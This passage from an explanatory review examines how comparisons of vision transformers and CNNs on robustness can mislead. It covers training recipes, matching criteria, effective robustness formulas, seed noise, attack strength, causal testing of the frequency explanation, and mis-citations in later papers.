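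Architecture and training recipe can interact strongly in real experiments. In Bai and colleagues' adversarial experiments, DeiT-S scored 8.4 points lower when trained with the CNN's whole recipe, not just with SGD. In Singh and colleagues' adversarial experiments, a larger weight decay alone reversed the order of the two networks, a swing of 13 points.

An architecture comparison needs more than one shared training recipe. It is more informative to train both networks with both recipes and report all four scores, including any failures.

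### Architecture as a bundle

An architecture also combines several design choices. Even with two options each for the stem, kernel size, activation function, normalisation and attention, there are 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 possible networks, some of which would probably not train. Training each network with two recipes and three random seeds per recipe would take 192 runs.

Researchers usually change one part at a time, but the effect of each change depends on which other parts are already in place. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, large kernels lowered the corruption error of some CNNs but brought almost no further improvement once the networks had patch stems and fewer activation and normalisation layers. If the team had tested kernel size only after making those other changes, they might have concluded that it hardly matters for corrupted images.

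Swapping a ResNet for a ViT can show that the differences between them matter in combination. To attribute an effect to attention, a researcher has to change only attention. Replacing attention with depth-wise convolution inside a ViT's layout, as in Singh and colleagues' isotropic ConvNeXt, comes much closer to this than comparing DeiT-S with ResNet-50.

### Matching size, computation or accuracy

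The comparisons in this literature match networks by parameters, computation or clean accuracy. Parameter counts are the easiest to find but can mislead badly. Pinto and colleagues point to ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16, which have 307 and 305 million parameters but need about 15 and 61 billion operations per image. ViT-L/32 needs about a quarter of the computation because its 32-pixel patches cut the image into 49 tokens instead of 196, and each network applies its weights to every token. ViT-L/32 is also less accurate and less robust than the much smaller ViT-B/32.

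Matching computation avoids this problem, but the number of operations doesn't determine how fast a network runs on real hardware. Park and Kim matched their networks by training speed for a similar reason.

Clean accuracy is a result of training, not a property of the design. Matching it is useful because a more accurate network usually also does better on damaged images, but doing so can make the networks unequal in other ways. To match DeiT-S after 300 epochs of training, Bai and colleagues needed a ResNet-101 with twice the parameters. The alternative is to weaken the more accurate network until it matches, but then the comparison leaves out the version people would use.

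### Effective robustness

One can estimate how well a network should do on shifted images given its clean accuracy and count only the excess, instead of searching for pairs with equal accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call this excess effective robustness. In their example, network A falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and network B falls from 90% to 76%. B has the higher score on shifted images, although it lost 14 points and A lost 5.

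To set the expectation, they fitted a baseline β to 78 standard ImageNet networks with no special robustness training. For a network *f* with standard accuracy acc₁ and shifted accuracy acc₂, effective robustness is

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

The baseline is a straight line after a logit transformation, which replaces an accuracy *x* by the logarithm of its odds:

$$\text{logit}(\beta(x)) = w\,\text{logit}(x)+b,\qquad \text{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

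Suppose *w* = 1 and *b* = −ln 2, so that the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. An accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which become 2 to 1, or 66.7%. An accuracy of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. Network A scored 75%, so its effective robustness is 75 − 66.7 = +8.3 points. Network B scored 76%, so its effective robustness is 76 − 81.8 = −5.8 points.

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 networks under 213 test conditions. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, a network's accuracy was almost perfectly predicted by its accuracy on the original test set. Changing the architecture brought little robustness beyond what the higher original accuracy predicted. The main exception to the trend was training on larger and more varied data, which helped only some networks. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above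 the accuracy the trend predicted, while a ResNet-101 trained on Google's JFT images was 0.2 points below it. The study appeared a few months before the ViT, so it doesn't show whether transformers are also an exception.

Bai and colleagues' results after 300 training epochs allow a rough test of whether higher clean accuracy explains the transformers' lead. A logit baseline fitted to their ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-200 predicts Stylized-ImageNet scores of 11.3% for DeiT-S and 13.4% for DeiT-B. The transformers scored 15.1% and 17.9%, an effective robustness of 3.8 and 4.5 points over the ResNets. The baseline is fitted to only three networks, and stylised images are not a natural shift like those for which the trend held best. Still, higher clean accuracy doesn't explain the lead in this experiment.

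The method has limits that matter for comparing ViTs with CNNs:

- **A bent baseline.** The selection of ImageNet-A with a ResNet-50 bends its trend line. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score near chance there, while more accurate ones improve steeply. Above that point, a small lead in clean accuracy can turn into a large lead on ImageNet-A.
- **Getting worse on both tests.** Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that takes the worst of several neighbouring video frames. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s scored 8.5 points lower there than the ResNet-50s they came from. Taori and colleagues therefore also report this change in the shifted accuracy itself, which they call relative robustness.
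- **Different training data.** The baseline assumes that the standard test resembles what every network trained on.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows that when networks have different training data, the choice of reference test can reverse which ones look more robust. It compares networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC networks mostly looked more robust when the reference was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet networks did when it was accuracy on held-out YFCC pictures. Each group looked better when the reference test came from the other group's training source, because its low score there lowered the accuracy expected of it on ImageNetV2.

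Their remedy predicts shifted accuracy from both reference tests, *x* and *y*, at once:

$$\text{logit}(\beta(x,y)) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x)+w_y\,\text{logit}(y)+b$$

Comparisons between ViTs and CNNs are safer when the networks have the same pretraining data. Shi and colleagues tested 89 ImageNet-trained networks on a shifted version of the small-image dataset CIFAR-10. The networks' average effective robustness was 3.9 points when computed from CIFAR-10 accuracy alone, but 0.6 points when computed from both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet accuracy. Many of the ViTs in the 2021 studies were pretrained on ImageNet-21k or JFT and many of the CNNs were not, so computing effective robustness from ImageNet accuracy alone could favour those ViTs.

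### Seeds and selection

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed give somewhat different networks, and testing on more images doesn't remove this variation. For Wang and colleagues' CNNs, the standard deviation on ImageNet-C was as high as 0.6 points. If two equally robust architectures both vary by that much and a researcher trains each once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2 ≈ 0.85 points. A gap of at least 1.7 points would then arise by chance about one time in twenty. Several published gaps between modern CNNs and transformers are no larger than that.

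Reporting the best of several runs biases the score upward. Suppose eight recipes are equally good and their scores differ only by seed noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The best of the eight will on average score about 0.85 points above the true value. Trying eight recipes for one network and only one for the other therefore favors the first. The remedy is to choose recipes on one set of images, report results on another, and run the same number of trials for each family.

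### Attack, radius and metric

The strength of the attack can change the ranking as well as the scores. Shao and colleagues attacked the same undefended networks with 40 steps of PGD and with AutoAttack:

| Network | PGD, radius 0.001 | AutoAttack, radius 0.001 | AutoAttack, radius 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 55.4% | 48.1% | 6.0% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 42.4% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Swin-S | 40.0% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
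| ResNet50-32x4d | 28.2% | 13.2% | 0.2% |

Swin-S scored 12 points higher than the ResNet under PGD but 5 points lower under AutoAttack. Someone who saw only the PGD results would have concluded that both transformers are more robust than the ResNet.

The apparent size of the gap depends on the attack radius and on whether the gap is expressed as a difference or a ratio. Under AutoAttack, the lead of ViT-S/16 over the ResNet shrinks from 35 points at a radius of 0.001 to 6 points at 0.003, while the ratio of their accuracies grows from under 4 to 30. The ratio of 30 is nearly meaningless because the ResNet's 0.2% accuracy at the larger radius is two images out of 1,000. Reporting accuracy over a range of radii, as Liu and colleagues did, makes the comparison less dependent on the choice of radius.

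Differences in training can affect even comparisons of guaranteed robustness. Shao and colleagues also used denoised randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, cleans them with a separate denoising network and takes a vote on the class. If the vote is clear enough, a formula gives a radius within which, with high probability, no attack can change the answer. At the smallest radius, 0.1, they certified 59.4% of images for ViT-S/16 and 45.8% for ResNet-50. But they had to train a denoiser for each classifier, and found this harder for the ResNets. With noise and denoiser in place, the ViT classified 64.8% of images correctly and the ResNets 47.8%. The ViT's certified lead may therefore reflect a better denoiser as much as a more robust classifier.

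### Testing whether an internal difference is the cause

ViTs and CNNs have measurable internal differences, such as how strongly their layers smooth features. If the smoother networks are also more robust, the smoothing may cause the robustness, or a third factor, such as augmentation or size, may produce both. Robust training can also produce the internal difference. Adversarial training reduced reliance on fine detail in both CNNs and transformers, so finding low reliance on fine detail in a robust network doesn't show that this trait came before the robustness.

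The measurement itself can also introduce a confound. Shao and colleagues supported the frequency explanation partly with a picture of the features in each network's first block, where CNNs show clear edges and lines and ViTs mostly don't. To get feature maps of equal size, they gave the CNNs images of 224×224 pixels and the ViTs images of 1792×1792. A 16×16 patch of the enlarged image covers the same area as 2×2 pixels at normal size, so it contains hardly any detail. The ViTs were processing images unlike those they were trained on, and the enlargement may partly explain the missing edges.

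A causal test has to change the property and leave the rest alone. For the frequency explanation, one could train a ResNet-50 with a fixed blur in its early layers at several strengths, with the same recipe and several seeds for each. A control network would get a fixed filter of the same size that doesn't smooth, because adding any layer might change robustness. The test then has several steps:

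1. Confirm with band-limited noise that the blur really reduced the network's reliance on high frequencies.
2. Attack each finished network with AutoAttack, with the blur included when the attack computes its gradients, so that the attacker can adapt to it.
3. Compare robust accuracy across blur strengths, and check how much clean accuracy the blur cost.
4. Make the opposite change in a ViT, for instance with AttnScale.

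If the frequency explanation is right, robust accuracy should rise with the blur in the CNN and fall in the ViT, and the gap between the two should narrow as their reliance on high frequencies becomes similar. If that reliance changes and robust accuracy doesn't, low reliance on high frequencies accompanies robustness but doesn't cause it. The same reasoning applies to shape bias, but training DeiT-S on stylised pictures was not a clean test, because it changed the images and the augmentation along with the bias.

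### The claim in later papers

Recent papers still repeat the 2021 explanations, sometimes alongside the results that weakened them. In *Hands-on Evaluation of Visual Transformers for Object Recognition and Detection*, Vlachogiannis and Koutsomitropoulos (2025) write that transformers rely on low-frequency features, which tolerate attacks, while CNNs depend on more vulnerable high-frequency ones. They cite Bai and colleagues for the claim that ViTs resist adversarial attacks better than CNNs of the same size, which is nearly the reverse of that study's conclusion, and add that the advantage shrinks when CNNs get similar training. Their experiments measure ordinary accuracy and object detection, so they don't test these claims.

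In their review *In Transformer We Trust?*, Mondal and Jagtap (2026) warn that early claims about ViTs rested on unfair comparisons, and report that CNNs can match ViTs against strong attacks. A few paragraphs later, they repeat the claim that ViTs did 4.3 times better than "comparable" BiT networks on ImageNet-A and credit this largely to the shape bias of self-attention. That figure appears to come from comparing a ViT with a CNN about a seventh of its size.

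The same review cites Shao and colleagues for the claim that frequency-aware adversarial training raises a ViT's robust accuracy to 59.8%, against 16.7% for CNNs. In that study, both figures are for networks without adversarial training, attacked at a radius of a quarter of a grey level. The 59.8% is for a ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, and the 16.7% is for VGG16, an older CNN. Shao and colleagues used frequency filters to analyse attacks, and they did not train the ViT on filtered attacks. Without the attack radius and training method, a reader could easily mistake these numbers for the results of a defended network at the standard 4/255.

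Comparisons that include newer kinds of network can have the same problem. The 58 models that Rahman and Lee compared include Sequencer, which uses recurrent layers instead of attention, and they tested it with pretrained weights "for convenience". Vision state-space models, which scan the patches in sequence and keep a running summary, also lack attention. To attribute robustness to the scanning, a researcher would have to train one of these models, a ViT and a ConvNeXt of similar computation on the same data, and also train each network with the recipes that suit the other two.
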